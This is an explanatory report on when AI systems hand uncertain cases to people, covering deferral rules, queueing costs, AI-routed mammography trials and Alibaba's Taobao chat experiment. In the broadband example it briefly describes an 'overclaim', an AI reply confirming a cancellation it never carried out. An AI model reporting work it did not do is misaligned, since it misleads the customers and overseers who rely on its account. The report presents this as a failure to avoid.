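# Passing uncertain cases from AI systems to people: handoff design, delay and trust, and reporting partial answers

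## How an automated system passes a case to a person

Many organisations let an AI system handle most cases and have people handle the rest. A case may be a customer's complaint, an X-ray, a post on a social network or a driverless car stopped at a blocked junction. *Escalation* is the decision to pass a case from the automated system to a person, whether the system, the user or a member of staff makes it. People cannot look at every case, so some selection is unavoidable. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite Facebook's own figures for spring 2023, which come to 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts a month for each reviewer.

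Dayos, a Singapore-based software company, divides the work on a much smaller scale. It gave its internal IT help desk to an AI agent, a program built on a language model that can act through other software. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes how Dayos scored each type of request before launch on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. The agent now handles password resets and similar requests, 60% of the total, without an engineer. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, it diagnoses the fault and writes a summary with a proposed fix, which an engineer must approve before anything happens. The agent does not handle the last 10%, which includes security changes.

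### One request with three parts

Suppose a customer writes to a broadband company at 10:00 and asks for three things in one message: the date their contract ends, a €100 refund because the company charged them twice in March, and the cancellation of Friday's engineer visit.

The company's AI system looks up the contract and gives the date. For the refund, it finds two payments in March, but the second may have been for a router, and the system estimates a one in five chance that its decision would be wrong. It sends the refund question to a member of staff. The engineer works for a contractor whose calendar the system cannot open, so the visit remains scheduled.

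The *trigger* is the condition that starts an escalation, which for the refund is low confidence. The *handoff* is the transfer to a person, who takes over the case or, as here, answers one question about it. The *handoff package* is the information that person receives. For this customer, a good package would include the original message, the work done (the contract date), the work not done (the refund and the visit), the reason for the escalation (a second payment of unclear purpose) and perhaps a suggested decision. A reviewer who received only the customer's name and the word "refund" would have to start again.

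If the reviewer opens the case at 10:15, the *handoff delay* is 15 minutes. The *response delay* is the time a machine or a person takes to produce one reply, which might be four seconds for the system's message to this customer. The *timeout default* is what the system does if nobody opens the case. The company could have it pay the refund after 24 hours, refuse it, or keep the request open and tell the customer so. Paying by default may be sensible for a €100 refund but would be reckless for one of €100,000.

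Meanwhile the customer has a *partial answer*, a reply that deals with only some parts of a request. A careful reply gives the contract date, says that a colleague is checking the refund, and notes that Friday's visit still stands but the customer can cancel it by phoning the contractor. The visit is then a *disclosed gap*, a part of the request that the reply states has not been dealt with. If the reply left the visit out, the customer might well assume that nobody was coming. Confirming the cancellation when the system has no record of cancelling the visit would be an *overclaim*.

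Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish two causes of low confidence: ambiguity and novelty. A case is ambiguous when the available information fits several answers, or when the model is too simple for the pattern it has to learn. A novel case is unlike anything in the training data. More data may help with novel cases but often doesn't help with ambiguous ones, so a company whose reviewers see mostly ambiguous cases should not expect them to stop arriving as its records grow.

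Other triggers have little to do with the machine's accuracy. The stakes may be high, as with Dayos's security changes, or the user may be angry or ask for a human being. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes half a million completed turns of work by Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and lists common reasons the agent stopped. It stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to clarify a vague request in 13%, because it lacked a password or other access in 12%, and to get approval for an action in 11%. A language model classified the stops, so the shares are approximate. Many of these stops concern a preference or password that only the user can supply, and a more accurate machine would need them too.

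### Approval of every action, and monitoring

With escalation, most cases never reach a person, and those that do are held until the person answers. Escalation resembles two other forms of human oversight. Under approval of every action, a person must agree to each step the machine proposes before the machine takes it. Under passive monitoring, the machine carries on without waiting, and a person who watches the record can step in or switch the machine off.

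Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, make similar distinctions based on the user's role. A "consultant" gives feedback and preferences throughout the work. An "approver" hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve alone or is about to do something consequential. An "observer" can read activity logs but can control the agent only through an emergency off-switch. The approver most closely matches a person who receives escalated cases. They treat the choice among these roles as a design decision separate from the agent's ability, so a very capable agent may still have to ask before each step.

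Asking a person to approve each step can cause what IMDA calls alert fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's permission prompts. It also reports that 1,053 paid testers caught a planted dangerous command only 13.6% of the time, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The exact figures may not carry over to other workplaces, because the testers were not working on their own projects and Anthropic was arguing for replacing the prompts with an automated check that blocks risky actions. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

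Anthropic found that people with around ten sessions of experience interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. But the more experienced users also let the agent run without approving each action more often, having moved from approving actions to monitoring the agent.

### Trust and avoidance

A company can find out how customers feel about such a system by asking them or by watching what they do, and the results may disagree. *Trust* is a user's belief that the system will do what is needed, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. *Avoidance* is the observable behaviour of choosing not to use the system. *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on people and machines, concludes that trust guides how far people rely on automation, particularly when it is too complex to understand fully. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026)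 still separates the two for measurement, treating trust as a subjective attitude and reliance as observable behaviour.

People may even turn more often to the source they trust less. In the interviews behind *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted human experts more than AI systems but used the AI more. One student knew that AI makes mistakes, valued being able to consult it without being judged, and admitted, "I use it way more than I probably should." The same students avoided people they trusted because asking them was socially uncomfortable. Interviews like these show that trust and use can differ, but not how often they do. Similarly, the broadband customer might believe that the chatbot will route the refund correctly but still phone the company to save 15 minutes.

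### A rule for passing a case on

A *deferral rule* decides, case by case, whether the machine or a person should answer. The idea began with the *reject option*, which lets a classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) decline to answer. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow with the version based on penalties. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for declining, Chow's rule is to answer only when the machine's confidence is greater than 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a yes-or-no question with c = 0.2. The machine answers "yes" if the probability of yes is above 80%, "no" if it is below 20%, and otherwise declines.

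Chow's rule puts a fixed price on declining and takes no account of who deals with the case next. That person may be excellent or may do worse than the machine. Work under the name of *learning to defer* added the comparison. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that if only mistakes matter, and a mistake costs the same whoever makes it, the best policy is to hand over exactly those cases in which the person is at least as likely to be right as the machine. They also allow an extra charge for consulting the person. (Such rules can be learned from data, as in the choice of which mammograms two radiologists should read.)

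With the cost of waiting included, a simple version of the rule is to pass the case on when

q_m × L > q_h × L + c + d × W

Here q_m and q_h are the probabilities that the machine and the person get the case wrong, L is the cost of an error, c is the cost of the person's time, d is the cost of each minute of delay and W is the expected wait in minutes. The left side is the company's expected loss if the machine decides. The right side is the expected loss if a person decides, plus the cost of the reviewer's time and the delay. The older rules are special cases. If L = 1, the person never errs and delay costs nothing, the inequality becomes q_m > c, which is Chow's rule. If the person's time and the delay both cost nothing, it becomes q_m > q_h, the comparison in Mozannar and Sontag.

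For the broadband refund, suppose a wrong decision costs €100 (L), the machine is wrong with probability 0.20 (q_m) and the reviewer with probability 0.05 (q_h), the reviewer's time costs €5 (c), and each minute of delay costs €0.50 (d). The expected cost is €20 if the machine decides. If the reviewer decides, it is €10 (€5 for errors and €5 for time) plus the cost of the delay. Passing the case on is therefore worthwhile only if the wait is shorter than 20 minutes.

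The result is sensitive to the machine's accuracy. If q_m were 0.10, the machine's expected error cost would be €10, the same as the combined cost of the reviewer's errors and time. Any wait would then make a handoff more expensive than letting the machine decide, even though the reviewer makes half as many mistakes. The cost of delay also varies greatly between uses. It is much higher for a car stopped in a live traffic lane than for a refund that can wait until the afternoon.

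In practice q_m is hard to know. One common method is to ask a language model the same question several times and use the agreement among its answers as a measure of confidence. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, note that high agreement does not guarantee a correct answer, so someone has to check how often answers at each level of agreement are right. In the setting they study, this can be checked only on cases that go to an expert. If the system becomes too confident about one kind of case and stops passing it on, it no longer gets the evidence that would correct the mistake.

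### How the queue changes the answer

The wait depends on how busy the reviewer is. The simplest model in queueing theory has one reviewer and a single line of cases, and its average wait is

W = a / (s × (s − a))

where a is the number of cases that arrive in an hour, s is the number the reviewer can clear in an hour, and W is in hours. (The textbook *Introduction to Queueing Theory and Stochastic Teletraffic Models* (2013) has the same formula in other symbols.) Take a reviewer who can clear 12 cases an hour, or one every five minutes on average. When 9 cases arrive in an hour, the wait is 9 / (12 × 3) = 0.25 hours, or 15 minutes. When 11 arrive, it is 11 / (12 × 1), about 0.92 hours, or 55 minutes. The workload has grown by 22% and the wait has almost quadrupled.

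A line forms even though the reviewer can keep up on average, because cases arrive in clusters and the reviewer can't save idle time for later. At 9 arrivals an hour, the reviewer is idle a quarter of the time and can clear a cluster fairly quickly. At 11, the reviewer is idle only a twelfth of the time, so a cluster takes longer to clear.

The same refund should therefore go to the reviewer at 9 arrivals an hour but stay with the machine at 11. For each set of costs, the table gives the resulting threshold for the machine's error probability.

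| Costs included | Pass the case on if the machine's error probability is above | Decision for the refund (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's time only | 5% | Pass on |
| Reviewer's time and errors | 10% | Pass on |
| The same, with a 15-minute wait | 17.5% | Pass on |
| The same, with a 55-minute wait | 37.5% | Keep with the machine |

The switch comes at about 9.6 arrivals an hour, where the average wait reaches 20 minutes.

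The formula assumes that cases arrive at random, independently of one another, at a steady average rate. It also assumes that handling times vary a good deal, with many short cases and a few long ones, that nobody leaves the line, and that arrivals stay below capacity, since otherwise the queue grows without limit. If every case took exactly five minutes, the average waits would be half as long, 7.5 and 27.5 minutes, but both decisions about the refund would stay the same. The assumption of independence matters more, and it fails when a single event triggers many requests at once, as happened with Waymo's driverless cars.

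A system with access to the queue can use its current length instead of an average. If each case takes five minutes, the refund is worth passing on only when three or fewer cases are ahead of it. Lykouris and Weng criticise content platforms for ignoring this. Platforms usually, they write, set two fixed limits on a post's estimated harmfulness, remove posts above the upper limit, keep those below the lower one and send the rest to reviewers. Too many posts fall between the limits on busy days, so the queue grows, while on quiet days reviewers have time for posts that the limits keep from them. Their alternative sends a post to review only if the expected loss from leaving it to the machine is greater than the estimated loss from delaying the review of other posts.

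The simple inequality leaves out that last cost. It counts a case's own wait but not the time the case adds to other cases' waits, so a company that uses it will tend to send its reviewers too many cases. In the queue with 9 arrivals an hour, one more case waits 15 minutes and adds about 60 minutes to the combined waits of other cases. If the company also values each of those added minutes at €0.50, the machine should keep the refund once arrivals exceed about 6.6 an hour, and so should keep it at 9.

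Saketos and colleagues use a rule that accounts for the congestion each handoff adds. The system passes a question on only if the expected penalty for a machine error exceeds the penalty for a review plus the expected increase in future penalties from a longer queue, so the confidence it needs to answer without review changes with the backlog. They assume that the expert is always right, which favours passing cases on. They used 50,000 medical questions to compare a version that learns the machine's accuracy as it goes with a method that ignored the queue. When the expert could clear each question before the next one came, accounting for the queue brought no benefit. With a slower expert, questions piled up and the method that ignored the queue did markedly worse.

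## Choosing which mammograms two radiologists read

Breast-screening programmes in Europe usually have two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray). The second reading catches some cancers that the first missed, but radiologists are scarce and very few of the women screened have cancer. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether software could choose which mammograms need two readers. From April 2021 to December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women in southwest Sweden to ordinary double reading or to a procedure that used AI.

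### How the risk score set the number of readers

A program called Transpara scored each examination in the AI group for cancer risk, from 1 (lowest) to 10 (highest). One radiologist read each examination that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10. The scale is meant to put about a tenth of examinations at each score, but in the full trial only 7.2% scored 10.

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, reported on the first 80,000 women. The table covers those in the AI group.

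| Risk score | Radiologists | AI marks on the image | Examinations | Cancers found at screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 (low) | One | No | 30,464 | 6 |
| 8–9 (intermediate) | One | Yes | 6,351 | 30 |
| 10 (high) | Two | Yes | 2,875 | 208 |

Radiologists found a cancer in one of every 14 examinations in the top band and in about one of every 5,000 in the bottom band. At 50 readings an hour, the rate Lång and colleagues assume, a radiologist would spend about 100 hours on low-risk examinations for each cancer found.

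The radiologists saw every examination's risk score in their worklist and on the image screen. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas and scored each one. Radiologists first read the image without the marks and then switched them on. A "10H" flag identified roughly the 1% of examinations with the highest risk, and radiologists had instructions to recall those women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of the women flagged.

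### What the trial found

Radiologists did 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the control group, a reduction of 44.2%. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, report that radiologists nevertheless detected more cancers in the AI group, 338 against 262, with almost the same number of false alarms, 772 against 765. The researchers did not measure how many hours the radiologists saved.

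The trial's main question took longer to answer because it concerned interval cancers, which screening does not detect and which are diagnosed before the next round or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. That is 12% fewer, but chance could easily explain the difference, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more.

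The researchers designed the trial to show non-inferiority, meaning that the new procedure is not worse than the old one by more than a set margin. They set the margin at 20% more interval cancers, taking the saving in work into account. The upper end of the confidence interval was 18% more, just inside the margin. The trial therefore supports the claim that radiologists can do 44% fewer readings without a large rise in missed cancers, but it does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

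Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group (roughly 338 of 420) and 73.8% in the control group (roughly 262 of 355). This percentage is the *sensitivity*, and its denominator includes both the cancers found at screening and the interval cancers. *Specificity*, the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

Most of the gain in sensitivity comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, since there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Ordinary screening might have found some of the 76 at the next round, and others might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade in situ cancers, the early growths most likely to be harmless. But the largest increase among invasive cancers was in the lowest grade.

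All the readings took place at one Swedish unit, with one AI product and mostly experienced radiologists. A programme with less experienced readers might do worse, especially on mammograms that only one of them reads.

### Why the trial cannot separate routing from marks

In the AI group, fewer mammograms got a second reading. Radiologists also saw risk scores and marks on the images, and had instructions to recall most women with scores in the top 1%. MASAI tested these changes together against double reading, so it cannot measure what each one contributed. Separating their effects would take more groups, such as one in which the score determined the number of readers but radiologists saw neither scores nor marks, and one in which two radiologists read every mammogram with the marks.

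Still, routing alone probably doesn't explain the extra cancers. Examinations that scored 10 were read twice, as they would have been in the control group, and nearly all the others were read only once. The increase in detection probably came from what radiologists knew as they read. Lång and colleagues had expected radiologists to overlook fewer cancers when they knew an examination was high risk, and to raise fewer false alarms when they knew it was low risk.

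Studies that used only part of the package are consistent with this explanation. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which radiologists read images without seeing the AI's results, and a high AI score could send an examination to a consensus meeting. Hernström and colleagues report that in one Swedish and one Hungarian study, one radiologist plus AI found 4–5% more cancers than two radiologists. In a Spanish study, two radiologists read every image with AI support. Detection rose from 5.7 to 8.1 cancers per 1,000 women, but the radiologists' workload did not fall. The Spanish comparison group came from earlier years, however, and the software differed between studies.

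### Letting the machine decide some cases alone

Routing by uncertainty sends people the examinations on which the AI's answer is unreliable and lets the AI decide the rest. Sarah Verboom of Radboud University and colleagues tested this on 41,469 past examinations from Utrecht, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025). Their model estimates the probability of cancer and, separately, how uncertain that probability is. If the uncertainty is high, two radiologists read the examination. Otherwise the model alone decides whether to clear or recall the woman.

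The researchers set the thresholds on half the data and tested them on the other half. The AI decided 38% of examinations. Cancer detection (6.6 per 1,000 against 6.7) and recalls (23.6 against 23.9) hardly changed. The AI alone would have made 19% of the recall decisions. Verboom notes that most women prefer at least one radiologist to read their mammogram.

AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a trial called AITIC, in which the AI cleared low-risk examinations alone and two radiologists with AI support read the rest. The trial's abstract, on the site of France's cancer agency, the Institut national du cancer (2026), reports that workload fell by 63.6% and the number of cancers detected rose by 15.2%. Recalls also rose by 14.8%, and the trial could not show that this increase was within its accepted margin.

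| AI's assessment | MASAI | AITIC | Utrecht study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly low risk | One radiologist | AI alone | AI alone |
| In between or uncertain | One radiologist | Two radiologists | Two radiologists |
| Clearly high risk | Two radiologists | Two radiologists | AI alone |

If MASAI had let the software clear every examination that scored 1 to 7, radiologists would have avoided another 30,464 readings among the first 80,000 women, but they would have missed the six cancers they found in those examinations. They would also have lost a chance to act on information outside the image, such as a lump a woman had reported. Among women who scored 1 to 9, 114 of the 440 recalls were based on reported symptoms.

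### CoDoC, a rule learned from past cases

A learned deferral rule can account for which examinations radiologists read well, which MASAI's threshold does not do. An early medical example is CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), which researchers at Google and their partners published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. CoDoC needs three inputs for each past case: the AI's score between 0 and 1, the clinician's opinion, and the true diagnosis, for instance from a biopsy (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023, *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*). For a new case it uses only the score. It doesn't need the image or access to the AI's internals, so a hospital can add it to a product that the hospital cannot alter.

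The preprint by Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, explains how CoDoC chooses its thresholds. The user picks a weight λ between 0 and 1, and the program maximises

λ × sensitivity + (1 − λ) × specificity

Take a score at which the AI would report disease. Passing the case to a clinician helps if the patient is healthy and the clinician recognises this. It does harm if the patient is ill and the clinician misses it. Deferral therefore pays when

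(1 − λ) × h > λ × m

Here h is the share of all healthy patients who both have that score and would be cleared by the clinician, and m is the share of all ill patients who both have that score and would be missed by the clinician. If λ is 0.5, h is 2% and m is 1%, deferral raises specificity by two percentage points and lowers sensitivity by one, so CoDoC passes these cases to the clinician. For scores at which the AI would report no disease, CoDoC weighs the ill patients the clinician would catch against the healthy patients the clinician would wrongly recall.

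The difference between the two sides is the *advantage function*, and CoDoC defers to the clinician when a case's score falls where this function is positive. Typically the clinician decides cases with middle scores and the AI decides those with very low or very high scores. With few past cases, many pairs of thresholds look equally good, so CoDoC smooths the data before comparing them, which leaves a single best pair. The smoothing helped when there were fewer than 1,000 past cases and made almost no difference with large data sets.

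CoDoC passed uncertain cases to the usual double reading in a test on the records of 25,856 British women. Compared with double reading of every examination, it produced 25% fewer false positives without missing more cancers, and it reduced the average number of readings per examination from 2.1 to 0.7.

CoDoC did less well on chest X-rays from Bangladesh, where the task was to decide who needed a tuberculosis test. It improved three of five commercial AI systems. The other two were already much better than the radiologists. To test whether any rule based on these two systems' scores could help, Dvijotham and colleagues allowed up to ten deferral ranges and trained the rule on the test data itself. Even with that unfair advantage, the rule barely improved the results.

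These simulations used old records and assumed that clinicians would judge a passed-on case just as they had when they read every case without AI. MASAI's design partly assumes the opposite, that radiologists read differently when they know the AI's score.

### Rules that respect limits on reviewers' time

CoDoC can include a penalty for each deferral, much like the penalty for using a person's time in the simple deferral rule. This reduces deferrals but does not guarantee that reviewers can keep up. Some later rules include a limit on reviewers' workload. Saketos and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Alves and colleagues that uses estimates of experts' error rates from past data to divide cases among them, while keeping each expert within a workload limit.

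Under such limits, the best expert for a case may not be the one who should receive it. Suppose radiologist A misreads 2% of difficult images and 1% of easy ones, while B misreads 8% and 2%. If there are 50 images of each kind and each radiologist can read 50, A should take the difficult ones and B the easy ones, even though A is better at both. The expected number of errors is then two, compared with 4.5 if they swap.

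Newer work does not assume that the hospital already knows how accurate each person is. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) presents a method that learns which cases each person or model handles well as the work goes on, while staying within long-run capacity limits for each. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) also accounts for changes in people's performance as their workload builds up. Saketos and colleagues consider how a queue affects learning. The system receives the correct answer only when the expert reaches the case, so a backlog delays the feedback as well as the decision.

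*Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a system by Strong and colleagues in which a language model passes uncertain diagnoses to a person, with a written summary of the main reasons for and against each one.

### When the model is confident and wrong

The model may confidently classify a difficult cancer as normal, and under routing by uncertainty, no radiologist would then see it. Verboom warns that neural networks tend to be overconfident. In the Utrecht test, the AI would have cleared a 52-year-old woman with an early, non-invasive cancer, and the uncertainty estimate classed that decision as certain.

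Risk scores can fail in a similar way. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares an older and a newer version of a screening program. The newer one gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share stayed at about 45%, so the upgrade helped mainly with cancers that radiologists were already finding. Under MASAI's rule, only one radiologist would read the mammograms for more than half of the interval cancers. A second reader could not have caught all of these. Lång and colleagues cite estimates that only 20–30% of interval cancers looked highly suspicious on the earlier mammogram.

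One response is *calibration*, which adjusts the scores to match observed frequencies. Of the examinations given a 2% probability of cancer, about 2% should turn out to show cancer. The adjustment may not hold at a new hospital. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran Google's mammography AI at 12 sites in Britain's National Health Service, without letting it affect care, the data differed enough from earlier data that they had to reset the threshold.

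Retuning on local cases can work. A mammography AI lost accuracy when Dvijotham and colleagues applied it to an American population it had not been trained on. After they fitted CoDoC to local records, the combined system had higher specificity than the radiologists, with 55% fewer readings.

But calibration corrects averages over groups of cases. MASAI's bottom band was low risk overall, but six women in it still had cancers that a radiologist found. A separate uncertainty estimate can identify some individual mistakes. The Utrecht researchers show two invasive cancers that their model would have cleared but its uncertainty estimate would have sent to radiologists.

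Another response is to send people a random sample of the cases the machine would otherwise have handled alone. This audit provides feedback on cases where the system would otherwise get none, but the sample must be large when errors are rare. If auditors check n cases and find no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that the machine misses fewer than one cancer in 1,000 cleared examinations would therefore take about 3,000 audited examinations with no misses. Showing that it misses fewer than one in 5,000 would take about 15,000.

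In AITIC, the same women's examinations also went through ordinary double reading, so every case was in effect audited. A hospital could not do this routinely without giving up the reduction in workload.

Auditors may also repeat the AI's mistake. In the Utrecht case of the 52-year-old woman, the first radiologist saw nothing suspicious either, and only the second did. An audit by a single reader could therefore have confirmed the wrong answer. Cancer registries provide a later check because they record interval cancers whether a radiologist or the AI cleared the image, but that information can take two years to arrive.

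## When a person should take over a customer's chat: the Taobao experiment

When a person takes over a chat from a chatbot partly determines how hard the case is, because the customer may already have explained the problem three times and lost patience. In August 2024 Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, ran an experiment on this kind of handoff at Taobao, its main shopping site. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses the results, which cover 647 customer-service workers and 680,676 chats.

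### How the AI agent and the workers shared the chats

Taobao's roughly 38,000 service workers are freelancers who answer customers remotely by text. They follow standard decision trees that prescribe a reply or an action for each common situation. A worker has about three chats open at once.

In May 2024 Alibaba introduced an AI agent that works out the customer's problem from the order and earlier messages, asks follow-up questions and then applies the same standard procedures. Alibaba let it handle only chats about standardised problems, which made up less than 10% of all chats. Wang and colleagues call these chats AI-eligible.

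Each eligible chat had a designated worker, who could watch it on a separate screen and had to finish it after an escalation. The customer therefore didn't join a new queue, although the worker was often busy with other chats. An escalation could start in three ways. In a *technical escalation*, an algorithm detected that the customer's request had gone beyond what the agent could do. In an *emotional escalation*, a second algorithm detected signs of frustration or of doubt about the service. In a *worker-initiated escalation*, the worker stepped in before either algorithm reacted.

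In one sample chat where the agent failed, a customer had paid 653 for a product but received a refund of only 598. The agent checked the refund order, found that it had gone through and replied that there was no problem with it. The worker who took over found that the refund request had left out a service fee, and refunded the rest.

Alibaba paid workers per chat. For ordinary chats, it multiplied this pay by a bonus coefficient that depended on quality. For eligible chats, it paid by volume, whether the agent or a worker had done the work, and Wang and colleagues mention no quality bonus.

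Alibaba randomly assigned 302 workers to the treatment group and 345 to the control group. Neither group used the agent in the first two weeks of August. From 15 to 31 August, the treated workers supervised the agent on eligible chats and handled all other chats themselves, while the control workers handled all of their chats themselves. Supervision was a small part of the treated workers' job, since they supervised 11,507 chats in total, or about 38 each in 17 days.

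### Faster chats and lower ratings

Wang and colleagues compared how each group's results changed between the two halves of the month. On eligible chats, the agent reduced average duration by 16.8%, but customers' ratings fell by 0.412 points on a five-point scale.

The effect on repeat contacts, in which a customer returns with the same problem within seven days, is less clear. The rate of repeat contacts rose by 2.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 0.6 points to a rise of 5.2 points. Wang and colleagues found a statistically significant rise of 2.5 points when they repeated the analysis by hour instead of by day. They describe the effect as limited, but a small increase seems more likely than none because the two estimates are so close.

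Treated workers did slightly better on the chats they handled alone. These chats were 1.8% shorter and their ratings were 0.091 points higher, with no change in repeat contacts. Wang and colleagues attribute this to attention, because workers switched away from these chats less often when the agent did part of their work. But the change in behaviour was small. Workers spent six fewer seconds away from each chat, compared with an average of 213 seconds, and the gain in ratings was only 0.058 points in the hourly analysis.

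Workers handled 16 chats alone for every eligible chat, so a small rise in ratings for those chats could offset a large drop for the eligible ones. The average rating across all chats rose by 0.055 points, which chance could explain. A manager who watched only that average would not have noticed that customers were less satisfied with the chats the agent handled.

### Results for each trigger

To compare the triggers, Wang and colleagues matched 11,069 of the 11,507 supervised chats with similar eligible chats that control workers had handled from start to finish. The table gives the difference between the supervised chats and their matches.

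| What ended the agent's work | Chats | Share | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation | 4,879 | 44.1% | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Emotional escalation | 954 | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6.0 points | −0.928 |
| Worker-initiated escalation | 1,362 | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.524 |
| No escalation | 3,874 | 35.0% | −64.6% | No clear change | −0.858 |

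The percentages for duration are approximate. Wang and colleagues estimated changes in the logarithm of duration and read the coefficients directly as percentages, which works well only for small changes. A coefficient of 0.408 means that chats took about 50% longer, because e^0.408 is about 1.50. The chats without an escalation were about 48% shorter, rather than the reported 64.6%.

After a technical escalation, workers got the same ratings as if they had handled the whole chat, with a confidence interval of about 0.18 points either way. These chats took longer because the agent tried first.

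Emotional escalations went badly on every measure. They took much longer, more customers came back with the same problem, and ratings were almost a point lower.

Worker-initiated escalations had better results than emotional ones, but the evidence is stronger for repeat contacts than for ratings. The gap in repeat contacts is 9.2 percentage points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap in ratings is 0.40 points, and the standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.10 to 0.90, which includes zero. Earlier takeover by a worker may protect ratings, but these data do not establish that it does.

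The agent finished about a third of its chats alone, and customers rated these 0.858 points lower than similar chats with a person. When each row's change in rating is weighted by its number of chats, the unescalated chats account for about two-thirds of the total drop in ratings and the emotional escalations for less than a fifth. Wang and colleagues suggest that customers disliked how the agent communicated, since customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem, but the study did not test this explanation directly.

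The loss on unescalated chats limits what a better frustration alarm could achieve. Many of these customers were dissatisfied, but neither algorithm reacted and no worker stepped in. A customer may give two stars without writing anything angry. To find such cases, a company would need to study low ratings or have people check a random sample of the chats the agent finished, much as a hospital could audit mammograms that software had cleared.

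### Late takeover and workers' effort

Wang and colleagues argue that emotional escalations had poor results because the algorithm reacts only after frustration has built up, and the worker who receives the chat then thinks it is beyond saving and makes less effort. They relate this to *learned helplessness*, the passivity that develops when people find that their actions make no difference.

The records support the first step. Emotional escalations came late in the chat, much later than technical or worker-initiated ones. Judging by the average numbers of rounds (exchanges of messages), the agent had handled roughly seven before an emotional escalation, about three before a technical one, and between three and four before a worker stepped in unprompted. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because an algorithm that looks for frustration can't react until the customer shows some.

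The evidence for reduced effort is weaker. A language model scored workers' messages after each takeover for empathy, information seeking, solution quality and proactivity, such as following up without being asked. Its scores matched human coders' scores in 92–95% of 500 sampled chats.

| After the takeover | Technical | Emotional | Worker-initiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages from the worker | 10.0 | 8.9 | 9.9 |
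| Average response delay | 20.0 seconds | 21.0 seconds | 18.7 seconds |
| Empathy (1–3) | 1.73 | 1.71 | 1.69 |
| Information seeking (1–3) | 1.57 | 1.47 | 1.60 |
| Quality of solutions (1–3) | 1.86 | 1.71 | 1.86 |
| Chats with a proactive worker | 58% | 44% | 57% |

Most of these differences are small. In emotional escalations, workers sent about one message fewer than in technical ones and took one second longer to reply, a difference that chance could explain. The clearest gap is in proactivity. Workers contributed a similar number of rounds in emotional and technical escalations, at 5.1 and 5.5. Wang and colleagues point out that this was only 43% of the rounds in emotional escalations, compared with 65% in technical ones, but the workers' share falls automatically when the takeover comes late.

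A worker may be less active without making less effort. After seven rounds the customer has probably given the order number and described the problem, so the worker has less to ask. The standard procedures may also rule out what the customer wants, leaving the worker little to offer except another refusal.

The theory of learned helplessness fits the experiment only loosely. Treated workers received 972 emotional escalations over the 17 days, an average of about three per worker. That gave them few chances to learn from the agent's failures that stepping in is pointless, although they had presumably dealt with many angry customers before.

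Research on ordinary chats between customers and human agents suggests the opposite. *Do Customer Emotions Affect Agent Speed?* (Altman, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2021) compared messages within the same service request to hold its difficulty constant. When customers expressed negative emotions, agents took longer to reply, but they wrote longer messages and needed more of them. Slow replies also made customers angrier. So anger alone does not usually make service workers write less. Perhaps workers respond differently to anger that a machine caused before they joined the chat, but neither study tested this.

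Pay may also have contributed, because a flat fee per chat gives workers little financial reason to spend ten more minutes on an angry customer. But Alibaba also paid a flat fee for technical escalations, in which workers were more proactive, so pay can explain the difference only if it matters more when a chat looks hopeless.

The late takeover is therefore well documented, and workers probably made somewhat less effort afterwards. But one missing message and less initiative seem unlikely to explain most of a 0.928-point loss.

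### Whether these customers were harder to satisfy

Alibaba randomised which workers had the AI agent, but not what triggered escalations. The estimated overall effects on eligible chats are therefore much more reliable than the comparison between kinds of escalation, which depends on how well the matching worked.

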